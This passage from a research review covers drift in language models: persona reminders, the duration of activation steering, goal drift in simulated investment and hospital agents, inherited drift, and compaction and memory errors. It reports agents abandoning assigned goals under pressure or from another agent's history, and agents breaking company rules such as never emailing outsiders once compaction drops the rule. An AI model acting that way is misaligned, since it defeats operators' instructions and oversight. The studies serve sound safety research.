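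All six slopes are negative, but this is weak evidence for the model, because they would also tend to be negative if D had no memory and each turn's value were an independent draw around a fixed average. An unusually high value would then usually be followed by a lower one. The covariance between D(t) and the next change would be −Var(D) and the variance of the change would be 2Var(D), so the fitted line would have a slope of −1 and explain half the variance in the change. Four of the six slopes are within 0.25 of −1, and in three of the six fits the line explains between 49% and 54% of the variance. The data fit a constant level with random noise about as well as they fit a plateau with a restoring force.

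Some estimates don't fit the theory. With the estimated slope of −2.44, every departure from the plateau would reverse direction and grow by 44% each turn, so the plateau would not be stable. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated plateau was higher with reminders than without. An eight-turn conversation contains only seven changes from one turn to the next, so none of these estimates can be precise.

Divergence did not keep growing over these short conversations, and reminders at the fourth and seventh turns helped, lowering average divergence by 6–12% in the customer simulations. It is unknown how long a reminder's effect lasts. Taken literally, a slope of −1 would mean that the effect is gone after one turn.

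### When to remind a model, and of what

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the student's recent messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the persona was fading.

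Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Others came only when the score had moved more than about four points from the first rating. Generic reminders told the model to remember its persona, while full reminders repeated the whole persona description. For a third kind, another model compared the recent ratings with the first ones and wrote a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness.

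| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Generic, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Generic, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

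Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Sending reminders only when the score moved had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. It typically took four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule, and it can only respond after some drift has happened.

The specific instructions worked much better, but 87% is probably too high an estimate of how well they preserved the persona. The model that wrote them was given the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so it could correct exactly what the judges would score. Still, Kruthof's results also suggest that repeating the rules has limits. Reflecting on the original constraints partway through helped some models but not others, perhaps because the models could already restate the constraints and needed to be told which one they were breaking.

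The reminders' effects were short-lived. Leins and colleagues also ran conversations with two extra reminders, so that one followed every rating from the second to the sixth. At the sixth rating, only these conversations had just received a reminder, and their scores were higher by 3.4 points with generic reminders and 4.6 points with full ones. By the last rating, both groups had just received a reminder, and the differences had shrunk to about 1.3 and 0.3 points.

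This fits the idea that reminders wear off, but the set-up made it more likely. The software deleted each reminder after the model had replied once, so the reminder could affect later replies only through that one. The effect of a reminder that stayed in the context might last longer.

The conversations without reminders help distinguish the three curves. The score fell by about 8 points between the first two ratings, then by about 2.4 points from each rating to the next. Drift slowed but had not reached a plateau after 28 turns. It could have been approaching one, or the scores may have been nearing zero, where they can't fall further.

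Leins and colleagues don't think their results directly contradict the plateaus that Dongre and colleagues report, because the two studies measured different things. The conversations also differed. An airline agent keeps asking about the booking, which may remind the simulated customer of its goal, while the student's friend never mentions the persona.

### What the measures can miss

Judge models can rate any behaviour, but the ratings depend on which model is the judge. Kruthof had two models score the same proposals, and GPT-5.4 scored adherence 0.535 points lower on average than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Their estimates of the effect of pressure were closer, differing by at most 0.18 points for any model tested. Judges are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring how much drift there is, though they can still underestimate a change. In 67 conversations that people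 also rated, adherence fell under pressure by 1.11 points in the people's ratings and by 0.42 in the judge's.

Answers to probe questions are easier to compare, because the model answers the same question at every stage. But a model can describe its role correctly and still not follow it, as Kruthof's restatements show. Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by checking whether the answer was in French, not whether the model remembered that it should be. Their probe still replaced the user's latest message. If that message largely determines the model's persona, as Lu and colleagues' results suggest, a neutral question about London could hide drift that the real message would have revealed.

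Luo and Laban also used probes, asking a simulated client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during a conversation. They converted each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the earlier and later embeddings. This method needs no judge, but it doesn't distinguish drift from a reasonable change. A client who starts out anxious and feels calmer after good advice will appear to have drifted. A small change of wording that reverses an answer, such as adding "not", may also have little effect on the score.

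Dongre and colleagues compared a model with GPT-4.1, but two models give different probabilities from the first turn, before either could have drifted. Much of the gap between Llama 3.1 70B's plateau of about 15 and GPT-4.1's of less than 2 may come from this initial difference, so only the change over the conversation is evidence of drift. Leins and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each conversation with its own first rating. But that rating came after four turns, so their measure leaves out any earlier drift, and a model that played the student badly from the beginning would count as stable.

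## How long activation steering lasts

A reminder influences a model through the text. Activation steering, like the capping that Lu and colleagues used, changes the hidden states directly.

"Steering decay" can mean that the behaviour disappears after the steering stops, that it weakens while the steering continues, or that the added vector loses its effect within a single pass through the model as later layers process it.

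### Building and adding a vector

Most steering vectors come from comparing two sets of examples. To build one for politeness, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, used 100 polite and 100 impolite sentences:

1. They ran the model on each sentence and recorded the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
2. They averaged the hidden states of each group.
3. They subtracted the impolite average from the polite one and scaled the result to length 1.

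If hidden states had only two numbers, the averages might be (2, 5) for polite sentences and (2, 1) for impolite ones. The difference is (0, 4), which is scaled to length 1 to give the steering vector r = (0, 1). This method captures whatever distinguishes the two groups, so if the polite sentences were also longer, r would partly be a vector for length.

During generation, the software replaces the hidden state h at that layer with

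h + c r,

where c is the strength. With c = 3, the state (1, 2) becomes (1, 5). Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the hidden states. Researchers often add the vector at every generated token, which is called full steering. Too much steering damages the text, so studies usually also check how well the steered model does on ordinary tasks.

### After steering stops

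Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering, which adds the vector only at the start. The one-token version changes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, from which the model generates the first token of its reply. The five-token version also changes the hidden states of the reply's first four tokens. In both versions, the model generates the rest of the reply without steering.

The experiments used two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests more often, sounding positive, being polite, and ending a maths solution in either of two formats. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced accuracy on other questions less, but full steering gave stronger control in some cases.

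In one refusal example, the steered model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because a reply that begins with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal anyway.

The formatting tasks are more informative. The model had up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem, and its last line had to be "The answer is" followed by the answer, either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Zhu and Zhu built each vector by comparing the same problems with and without the formatting instruction. Steering only the start still influenced the last line, after the reasoning in between. The plain-text version is the harder test, since models seem to box maths answers by default. Steering controlled the plain-text format better than a written instruction did.

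Comparing a single push with full steering is complicated because Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration, so a single push could be much stronger than any one push in full steering. They also scored each reply as a whole. Their results show that the effect can reach the end of an answer, but not how much of it fades along the way.

They worked out roughly how strong a single push must be to replace many weaker ones. Suppose that full steering pushes every position in a set S with strength λ, and that a later token gives position i an attention weight of a(i). One push at position j has about the same effect on the output of an attention head if its strength is

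β = λ × Σ a(i) / a(j),

where the sum runs over the positions in S. With λ = 0.1 and 128 positions that receive equal attention, β is 12.8. But if position j alone receives a quarter of the attention that goes to these positions, β is only 0.4. A single push can therefore go a long way if later tokens attend strongly to that position. Among the strengths tested on OLMo 3 7B, this value matched the attention output of full steering best. The formula assumes that nothing else in the model has changed, so it doesn't predict behaviour.

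Zhu and Zhu also tried reducing the steering strength gradually instead of stopping. In one schedule, it fell as exp(−t/128), halving about every 89 tokens. Gradual schedules gave more control on some tasks, but they didn't consistently beat steering only a short prefix on both control and accuracy.

In an older study, *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) compared three schedules on Mistral 7B: steering only the first step, steering every step equally, and reducing the strength linearly to zero. Steering only the first step mostly failed, except when the goal was safe or formal answers, which the model tended to give anyway.

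It failed most clearly at switching languages. Asked in English to name two types of desert biomes, and steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian word for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering produced Italian, but the text became nonsense at high strength. The decreasing schedule also produced Italian and kept the text more fluent.

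Both studies changed the step that produces the first token, so the timing doesn't explain why their results differ. Zhu and Zhu used newer models and chose the best layer and strength for each task, whereas Scalena and colleagues steered every layer. Zhu and Zhu also didn't try to switch languages. The results may differ partly because some first words limit what can follow more than others. For example, "Sorry" makes a refusal very likely, but "Due" can begin a sentence in either language.

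### Whether the text or the cache carries the effect

Steering the activations at the last prompt token can change the first word of the reply. It also changes the keys and values cached for that token at later layers, which every later token can attend to. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't show which of these changes carries the effect to later tokens.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured the cache's contribution directly with a vector that makes a reasoning model check its work less often. To build it, Vitenko used one trained model to describe hidden states in words and another to turn descriptions back into hidden states. At 35 points where a model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict an ordinary next step instead. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states for the edited and original descriptions. Adding it at paragraph breaks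 shortened Qwen3-1.7B's answers to school maths problems by 45.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

For the cache test, Vitenko took 789 steered answers to hard questions, about 1.9 million tokens in total, and ran the same tokens through the model twice, once with steering and once without. About 1% of tokens came directly after a steered paragraph break, and steering typically changed their probability by a factor of about 800. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For 99.1% of these, the probability changed by less than 20%, and the median change was zero.

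The effect on later paragraphs must therefore have come mostly through the text, although some influence through the cache remains possible. The remaining 0.9% is about 22 tokens per answer, and a few of those could be forking tokens. Many of the other tokens were probably near certain, so their probabilities had little room to change.

Other experiments show that the cache can matter more. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues tried to make small models reason step by step by editing the cache once, after the model had processed the prompt. At every layer, they added one vector to the last prompt token's cached key and another to its cached value. They derived the vectors by comparing two sets of prompts, one whose examples included reasoning and one whose examples gave only answers.

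Accuracy rose in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark with greedy decoding, though often by less than two percentage points, and in 14 of 24 with random sampling. The largest gain with greedy decoding was from 74.3% to 79.3%, for Llama-3.2-3B on science questions, but the same model's accuracy fell slightly on school maths. Any change in these replies must have started with the cache, since nothing else was edited. But once the model had written different words, those words could have sustained the change.

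In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced much larger parts of the cache. They told Llama-3.1-8B to be a terse, deadpan nurse and asked it why a sourdough starter had died. At each step, they overwrote its cached keys and values with those from a second run, in which the model played Priya, an anxious coding graduate. Overwriting them at layers 9 to 20 made the model write like Priya despite the nurse prompt, with words such as "um" and "sorry".

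In the main experiment, the second run had written its own reply, so the copied states also contained information about Priya's words. The researchers therefore added a control in which both runs processed exactly the same tokens and differed only in their system prompts. They measured how much closer the hidden state at layer 28 was to Priya's typical state than to the nurse's:

| Layers replaced | Priya's run wrote its own text | Both runs had the same text |
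|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 9–20 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 21–31 | 4.09 | 2.42 |
| All | 3.96 | 2.83 |

The shift towards Priya remained when no words came from her run, so the cache must have started it. But the cache may not account for the full 3.60. The shared text came from the altered nurse, who by then was using some of Priya's phrases, and those phrases could also move the hidden state. The researchers could check this by feeding the same text into the nurse's run without replacing anything.

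These results are compatible because the interventions changed very different amounts of the cache. Sun and colleagues replaced cached states at every step in up to 32 layers, while Vitenko changed about one token in a hundred. Berg and Kaiser steered whole passages and found an effect through both the text and the cache.

Prefix Steering changes activations at only one to five positions, which suggests that the effect lasts mainly through the text the model writes. But the steering can be strong, and later tokens may attend to the end of the prompt more than to an average paragraph break, so the cached activations may also carry the effect. Berg and Kaiser's method could settle the question by keeping the text that the model wrote after a steered start, rebuilding the cache without steering, and checking whether the last line still has the required format.

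### While steering continues

Repeated steering can keep working even if no single push has a lasting effect, because each new push can replace the effect of the last one. It could still weaken if the growing text increasingly counteracted it. To test this, Vitenko counted how many paragraphs opened with doubt at different points in answers to 120 questions. Vitenko used a very similar vector, again added at paragraph breaks, and a random vector of the same length as a control.

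| Position of paragraph | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade by the 50th paragraph. Only long answers have that many paragraphs, so the last rows probably describe harder questions than the first rows. The count also covers only English phrases such as "Wait", and a model can check its work without them. It would miss any doubts written in Chinese, and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to competition problems.

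Starting the steering later also made little difference. In a separate test, Vitenko began steering after 0, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the answers became 44–52% shorter in every case. The vector's effect therefore doesn't depend on steering the first few sentences of an answer.

A behaviour can become rarer over time even when the control does not decay. In replies of up to 150 tokens generated with an altered cache, Sun and colleagues found 16.7 of Priya's typical phrases per 100 words in the first 40 words and 11.9 per 100 words over the whole reply. The figures were similar, 17.5 and 11.7, when the model played Priya with no changes to the cache. The test had only three altered replies and five ordinary ones, but it shows why a measure of decay needs a baseline.

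Sun and colleagues also concluded that the model's own dynamics cancel the steering at each step and restore the hidden state. They added a vector towards Priya at layer 24 or 28 and compared each token's hidden state after the addition with the next token's state before its own addition. In three of four settings, the difference was almost exactly as large as the added vector and pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

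But this result can occur without any restoring force. Suppose that two consecutive tokens would both naturally be at position 5 along the vector, and a push moves the first one to 15. The second is still at 5, so the difference is −10. The second token's state at that layer comes from lower layers, which the push did not change, so the push could affect it only by changing the text. The measurement shows that pushes don't accumulate at the layer where the researchers add them, but it is little evidence of whether the behaviour lasts.

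### When the model returns to the question

Steering sometimes loses its effect while the vector is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models practical questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. Their vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features, many with a recognisable meaning. They set the strength of each vector so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

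In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. This second attempt scored 75, compared with zero for the first, but included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of the responses, it restarted and gave a better answer. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of responses. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have somehow caused the restarts.

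When the model restarts, it may be detecting the interference in its hidden states, or only that its text is off topic, much as models sometimes detect a planted reasoning error. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted 7.0–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the vector makes restarts rarer and less successful.

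After a restart, the model has to stay on topic while the vector keeps pushing it away. To see how much the new on-topic text helps, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 cases, scored for relevance on a separate scale:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| Written by the model after its own restart | 54.5 |

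On-topic text helps the model resist the vector, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model's own correction might guide it better than an ordinary passage does, or that restarting might activate other mechanisms. A simpler explanation may be that they defined self-correction cases as those in which the second attempt was better than the first, which excludes failures, but did not filter the continuations of the on-topic passages this way.

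The question in the prompt pulls the model back towards the topic, but usually not strongly enough to make it explicitly restart. The scoring would not count a model that drifted back to the question without saying so. Telling the model to get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. The experiments did not test steering towards politeness or refusal, which might meet less resistance because a polite reply can still answer the question.

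### From layer to layer

Besides lasting across tokens, a steering vector's effect has to last through the remaining layers of the forward pass in which the vector is added. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether later layers quickly turn that effect into one that no longer depends on the vector itself.

In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. They then added a vector built from prompts with the correct answers to the models' activations, which made the right translation more likely again. To test whether the models still needed the vector, they subtracted it at a later layer but kept the changes the layers in between had made.

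In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The vector was added at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, and much of the effect survived only if the vector stayed in place until about layer 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen or layer 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The vector therefore hadn't worn off, since the later layers still depended on it, but the model hadn't converted it into a lasting state of its own.

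The vectors were also unusually large. In the two settings the researchers examined most closely, the vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama as the typical difference between that layer's hidden states on correct and shuffled prompts. When the researchers shrank the vectors to that typical length, the effect almost disappeared.

A more precise edit had a lasting effect. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of moves that could flip a hidden bit, and to write down the bit after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written bit without changing the printed letter. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

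With the second set of rules, they also let the model continue by itself. About 86% of runs were consistent with the edit at each of the next three steps. The edit lasted because the model used it to calculate the next bit, wrote that bit down and continued from there. This resembles Serval's ledger experiment, where a counter that was 10 too high stayed that way. How long an internal edit lasts may therefore depend less on its size than on whether the model writes something based on it.

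### From turn to turn

Over several turns of conversation, the effect of steering can build up until it damages the text. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this case. As Vitenko and Sun and colleagues summarise it, steering every token fills the cache with altered states, later tokens attend to them, and the output becomes incoherent after a few turns. Belitsky and colleagues give a similar reason for editing the cache only once.

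Vitenko found no such build-up within long answers. As the steered answers went on, paragraph length stayed about the same and repetition fell. This may be because paragraph breaks are only about 3–5% of tokens. Brief steering should be safer for the same reason, but the control has fewer chances to renew itself.

None of these studies steered a model in one turn and then tracked its behaviour over many later turns. In such a test, if the software discards the cache between turns and rebuilds it without steering, the earlier steering can affect later turns only through the text it helped produce. A new user message could also influence the behaviour more than what remains of the steering, since Lu and colleagues found that the latest message explained much of a model's position on the Assistant Axis.

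### Whether sensitivity makes controls short-lived

Brief steering is a perturbation. The earlier evidence that small perturbations grow and make texts diverge might therefore seem to imply that its effect cannot last, because the growing differences should soon overwhelm it.

The first premise holds for wording but much less for the other levels. Differences in hidden states don't necessarily grow while the text stays the same, and completely different texts often lead to the same answer. Jones found exponential growth in a loop that included steering, but the loop fed back averages of tokens rather than words.

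The second premise is true only in a broad sense. Unlike a rounding error, Vitenko's steering vector was as long as the hidden state itself, and its direction mattered, since a random vector of the same length hardly changed how often the model expressed doubt. Full steering also applies the vector again at every token, so it doesn't rely on a single early change.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Suppose brief steering raises the share of polite replies from 40% to 90%. A hundred steered replies could all differ from the first word on, and 90 could still be polite. The differences would weaken the control only if they also made the replies less polite.

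A simple model shows what the duration does depend on. Suppose that after steering stops, a polite reply turns impolite with probability a at each sentence, and an impolite one turns polite with probability b. The gap between the shares of polite replies with and without the initial steering then shrinks after n sentences by a factor of

(1 − a − b)ⁿ.

If a is 0.02 and b is 0.01, half of the gap is gone after about 23 sentences. If both are 0.001, this takes about 346 sentences. The formula doesn't include how fast the wording diverges. The model is too simple in that it ignores the possibility that a reply becomes less likely to change after it has been polite for a long time, as with the repetition loops that got harder to leave.

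Sensitivity to small changes can even make brief steering more effective. If a refusal and an ordinary answer are almost equally likely at the first word, a small change to the activations there can decide the whole reply. The same change would do little in the middle of a sentence whose next word is nearly certain.

The argument is right about one risk, that a control will be short-lived if the behaviour changes easily or if something keeps pulling the model back. The English question pulled the model back from replying in Italian, and reminders about a persona also seemed to wear off. But a politeness vector may last much longer than a language vector in the same model, so researchers have to measure each behaviour separately. They could estimate a and b by steering only the start of many replies and scoring each later sentence, with unsteered replies as a baseline.

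## How drift develops in long-running agents

An agent works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or sending an email, reads the result and chooses its next action. Over hours of work, this adds several ways for an early difference to last or disappear:

| Part of the loop | Usual effect on an early difference |
|---|---|
| Tool results, such as an error message | Can correct it, because they come from outside the model |
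| Files and other changes to the environment | Preserve it, whether it is progress or a mistake |
| Memory that the agent saves for later | Preserves it after the original text has gone |
| Compaction, in which a model replaces a long history with a summary | Erases much of it, but can also turn a guess into a fact |
| Irreversible actions, such as sending an email | Preserve it and rule out some corrections |

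Suppose an agent planning a trip gets a date wrong. The airline's website may reveal the mistake. If the agent misses this and saves the date in its notes, the error can affect a hotel booking days later, after compaction has removed the original search from the context. If the hotel gives no refunds, correcting the notes won't get the money back.

### Goal drift under competing pressures

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective in its instructions. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulation where the agent manages an investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. Each stock suits only one of these goals. News articles and emails from unhappy investors push the agent towards the other goal but don't order it to change.

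The drift score compares a run without pressure to a run with it. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the first run and 60% in the second, the score is 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, four models that had to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding the phrase "your one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore emissions reduced drift considerably.

The stronger prompt was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. The agent first pursued profit as a temporary, instrumental goal, then had to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones,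 so their portfolios still held stocks bought for profit.

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for drift: that the original instruction was too far back in the context, that the agent was continuing a pattern, and that some models were worse at keeping track of their goal. When they replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of such replies. They conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause and that how well a model keeps track of its goal plays a smaller part. The first conclusion fits the earlier finding that errors in a model's history make new errors more likely.

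In the test with random sentences, an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any other goal. This weakens the evidence from the test, which Arike and colleagues call only suggestive.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. They used a simpler score, which equals the share of money in the wrong stocks when all the money is invested. During 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the scores of the other seven model variants stayed at practically zero.

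The researchers then gave the other models the history of one GPT-4o mini run that had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version where the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal.

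The system prompt and the type of pressure were the same as before, and these models had not drifted when they wrote their own history. The drift must therefore have come from what they inherited, which was mostly the transcript but also a portfolio of the wrong stocks. Those stocks keep the score high until the new model sells them, which could explain a slow recovery but not why some models made the drift worse. Giving the models a GPT-4o mini history *without* drift would show whether another model's writing is disruptive even when it contains no drift.

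Arike and colleagues had seen a weaker form of this effect when they made two models continue each other's histories, to test whether one was better at following its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks only when it continued GPT-4o mini's history, and GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

A model's own history can also outweigh its instructions. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude usually switched when thinking was turned on.

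Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was assigned to prioritize insured patients while staff messages and patient deaths pushed it to prioritize the sickest. When models continued from the history of an agent that had drifted, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think recovery was easier because the task, sorting a queue, was simpler. The drift score measures how closely an agent follows its assigned goal, not whether that goal is good.

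### Persona drift in coding sessions

*ContextEcho* looks for persona drift in real coding sessions. The researchers copied the context at some point in a session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. A model might say that it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after hours of coding.

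Another model rated how well each answer fit the usual assistant persona, from 0 to 3. To control for length, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns. The drift gap is the rating after filler minus the rating after the real session.

Of 23 models from 10 organisations given the same long session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In tests of newer models from September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and about zero for GPT-6. Answers to factual questions, such as seven times eight, were almost unaffected.

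The shift came early and did not keep growing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 after one step and was 0.84 after 1,500. For Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Across 57 sessions read by Claude Sonnet 5, the gap shrank slightly over time. A quickly reached plateau fits these results best of the three drift curves described earlier.

Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect, so the shift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context and not on particular events. This may be why compaction didn't reset the shift, since a summary of coding work is still about coding work. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.02).

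The 23 models all read a session that Claude had written, so most of them may simply have picked up Claude's style. The experiment doesn't show how much each would drift in a session of its own. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the judge. For Sonnet 5, five judge models gave average gaps between −0.12 and 0.17, so they disagreed even about the direction. They did agree that Haiku 4.5 drifted more.

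Naming a favourite language is harmless, but the same sessions also affected whether models followed formatting instructions. When asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models broke the rule 18 to 53 percentage points more often after these sessions than after filler. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote much longer answers.

### What compaction loses

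According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), agents usually compact their history either when the context is nearly full or at fixed intervals. Waiting until the context is nearly full leaves old mistakes in it for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt unfinished work and remove details the agent still needs.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction harms an agent's work. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped one successful run of each task partway through. One of 12 models then shortened the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from there. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

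Compaction probably didn't cause all of these failures. The agent had only as many actions left as the successful run had needed, so a slightly longer route counted as a failure. An agent that solves a task three times in a row may still fail on the fourth.

Later compaction lowered success in web research but raised it in programming. In web research, where findings exist only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% because the edited files preserved much of the work. Even without history or a summary, an agent that started from those files succeeded 58–72% of the time.

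Compaction can introduce errors as well as remove them. When Chen and colleagues examined the failed runs, they found that the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work if a summary had left out something critical. The agent also stopped too early with a wrong result more often if a summary had presented a guess as fact.

Standing rules are especially easy to lose, because they may seem irrelevant to the current task. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. Seven models never broke a rule that was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke one in 30% of cases. In a subset of cases, a judge model checked whether the summary had kept the rule. The models broke it in 38% of cases where it was missing and in none where it was still there.

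Chen confirmed the cause with GLM-5.1. Deleting the rule from a summary led to violations in 60% of cases, and restoring it eliminated them. There were also no violations with a long context that had not been compacted. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it wrote the summaries itself and in 53% when a DeepSeek model wrote them.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules but only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, which models often follow without instructions. In the drift that Kruthof found, models stretched constraints they could still restate, whereas after compaction the agent may have no way of knowing that there was a rule.

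### Errors in memory

An error can also outlast the conversation it came from. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in one reply in each of 144 conversations with two 7-billion-parameter models. The error could reach later replies because the system saved it to memory or because the user's next question was based on it. The researchers tested each route separately and both together.

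The error's influence generally faded with each turn, but it lasted longer through memory. Sometimes the error stayed in memory after it had disappeared from the replies, so a direct question could bring it back. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the questions removed 27.5%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. The separate effects add up to 97.7%, close to the combined effect, so memory and the questions seem to carry the error largely independently.

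*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a wrong lesson in an agent's memory can shape later runs, from which the agent then writes new lessons. Some of these could repeat the error, so deleting the original lesson may not be enough to correct it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated summarising can also gradually change how strong a stored preference is. For example, "prefers trains when convenient" might become "prefers trains" and then "refuses to fly".

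*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents cases of "state drift", in which an agent acts on an old version of a fact even though the current version is in its context.

### Telling drift from chance

If an agent abandons its goal in one run, the cause may be drift or chance, so evidence of drift has to come from many runs.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 500 programming tasks ten times in each of 12 set-ups, or 60,000 runs. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and results varied even at temperature 0. The overall score for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a model that scores three points lower after a change may not be worse.

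However, early divergence often made no difference to the outcome. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Many tasks must therefore have been nearly certain to succeed or fail, whichever path the agent took.

On other tasks, chance matters a lot. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

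Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent errors from random ones using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an agent's code passes a test with probability p, and the error is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The average error is then

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p),

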